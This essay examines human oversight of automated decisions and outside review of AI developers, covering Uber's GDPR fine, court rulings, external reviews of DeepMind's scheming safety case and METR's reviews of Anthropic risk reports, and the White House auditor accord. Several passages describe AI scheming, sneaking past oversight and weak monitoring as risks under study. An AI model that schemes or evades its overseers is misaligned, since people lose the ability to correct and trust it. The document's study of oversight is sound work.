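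The missing notes illustrate Banks's point. A therapist knows what she sent, an examiner knows what the summary contained, and an engineer at the provider knows how the software handles scans. If the three had talked for ten minutes, they might have found the fault in its first month.

However, Banks offers a theory and doesn't test whether better relationships reduce errors. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, which is a reason for some caution. Saying that oversight depends on everyone also carries a practical risk. If the therapist, the examiner and the engineer share responsibility for noticing the fault, each can reasonably say it was somebody else's job. The agency still needs a named person who is accountable if those conversations never happen.

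Some financial regulators also put less weight on the individual overseer. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. On this view, a bank should answer for a bad lending decision whether or not an employee approved it, so it can't use the employee as an excuse. The bank is also free to replace a human check that doesn't work with one that does.

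This seems right about who should answer for the review, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will question them. A bank's managers will hear about unpaid loans but perhaps never about wrongful refusals. Experiments on accountability have had mixed results, so making executives responsible won't by itself make reviews more careful. Accountability works best when somebody outside the bank can discover the harm.

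### When is human involvement real?

European authorities have had to decide whether a person really took part in a decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The most prominent cases concern Uber drivers.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to PPC Land, Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. It temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it flagged possible fraud, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, says the Dutch authority classed these measures as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". They significantly affected drivers,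 who couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

According to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), the authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing the decision. It says that people are involved today and that drivers can challenge a deactivation. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that only one GDPR fine, against Meta, has been larger.

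This was an easy case because the regulator found no human involvement at all. Courts have also considered cases in which people had some involvement. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said employees on its risk team had examined the drivers' cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic.

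In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a person's credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A company therefore can't escape the rule on automated decisions just because somebody else makes the final choice.

If the benefits agency were in Europe, a court could decide under these rulings that the model's recommendation is effectively the decision, because examiners sign almost every refusal it recommends. The agency would want records showing which documents each examiner opened, how long they spent and why they agreed. Without them, it might lose even if some examiners had done careful work.

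Hennis, who writes for a consultancy, suggests three tests for whether a review is real:

- The reviewer can reach a different outcome from the system's, and does so often enough to prove it.
- The reviewer can see why the system flagged this person.
- The reviewer has the time, training and standing to disagree.

These tests are a consultant's advice, not a legal standard, but they fit the court cases fairly well. The first is the easiest to measure and to misuse. The professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment often overruled the AI but still discriminated when the AI did. An agency that set its examiners a target of overruling 5% of recommendations would pass the test without protecting anyone.

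Hennis also points out that the GDPR puts this duty on whichever organisation decides about the person, even if another company built the software. The benefits agency could write a repair deadline into its contract with the provider, and perhaps a penalty for missing it, but the agency would still have to answer to the claimants.

Agencies that make decisions about Europeans may need both periodic reviews and real human involvement in each decision. A good periodic review wouldn't have protected Uber legally, because the law applies to each decision. The benefits agency wouldn't have learned why its summaries were incomplete through such involvement alone.

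Regulators are slow, too. More than 170 drivers complained through a French human rights group in 2020. The fine came six years later, four years after the period it covers, and the appeal will take longer still. A fine this large may deter other companies, but a driver who lost an account in 2019 needed someone inside Uber with the power to restore it.

### Insiders and outsiders

The benefits agency's findings might have more influence if outsiders made them, but insiders usually have better access. The agency's panel can open any file and question any examiner. Insiders also know how the programme works, but they depend on the agency for their salaries and may share its assumptions. Outsiders may find it easier to report problems, provided the agency shows them enough to find those problems.

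Some of the best-documented outside reviews are of companies that build the most advanced AI models. These reviews examine catastrophic risks rather than benefit claims, but the reviewers have had the same difficulties with access and independence.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much outside reviewers can do with little access. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the argument, with limited contact with the company.

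The reviewers found a weakness in DeepMind's assumption that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, and that a model would therefore need exceptional stealth to get past it. They cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers even though nobody had hidden anything. An accident isn't the same as sabotage, but this one shows that a single change can do enormous damage if the usual checks miss it. Insiders could have thought of this example, but people who know other industries were perhaps more likely to.

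The reviewers also couldn't answer some much simpler questions that a DeepMind employee could probably have settled in a morning. They didn't know whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm", so they had to write their own definition.

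### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has had much more access to Anthropic, and its reviews show what a company may ask for in return.

In May 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the finding seems to have led to a correction, though correcting a document is a much smaller burden than delaying a product.

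In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The reviewers' best guess was that this rating was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

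The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. But they saw nothing beyond that report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review but is weaker evidence about future ones, because a company may behave differently when the finding is worse. If a veto stopped a review, the public might not know that the review had existed.

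In November METR published a deeper assessment, for which Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An organisation could easily overlook a finding like this because the headline conclusion is unchanged.

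Readers could check much less this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a serious concern if faster development is itself a risk. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had happened and whether they affected its conclusions. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The benefits agency could use the same arrangement for medical files, which it can't publish either.

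Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges wrote before these later reviews, but after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

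The argument about authority is stronger than the one about friendship. METR has published criticism of Anthropic several times, which would be surprising if friendship kept it from speaking up, although outsiders can't tell whether reviewers without friends at the company would have been harsher. But METR can't order Anthropic to change anything. It can do the panel's job well and still depend on the company for every later step in the chain of responsibility.

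Outside reviewers also need something to measure against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature when there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The benefits agency's decisions are easier to audit. An outside auditor could take 400 of its files, decide the claims again and compare the results. If the agency and the auditor disagreed about a claim, they could at least argue about the same evidence.

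### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the US government persuaded six companies to accept a chain of responsibility of their own. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of control over its most advanced models:

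- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer is the most useful addition. Michigan's researchers published their findings about the sepsis alarm, but no committee had a duty to make sure the hospital acted on them. Under the accord, if the company ignores a finding, the committee has failed too. But none of the layers, as Mascellino describes them, involves telling the public what the auditor found.

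The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump as saying of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." Competitors have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they may also have a reason to keep the standards low for everyone.

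Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that hired the firm that designed its controls, gave it a narrow question and received a favourable report would keep the same promise as one that let a sceptical auditor look at everything. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones, and its writer would probably benefit too. New York City's experience still suggests that they have a point, since the state's auditors found far more potential problems in companies' bias audits than city staff had.

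The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

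As of December 6, 2026, none of these deadlines had passed. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company that signs a contract on December 31 will have met its deadline no matter when the auditor reports.
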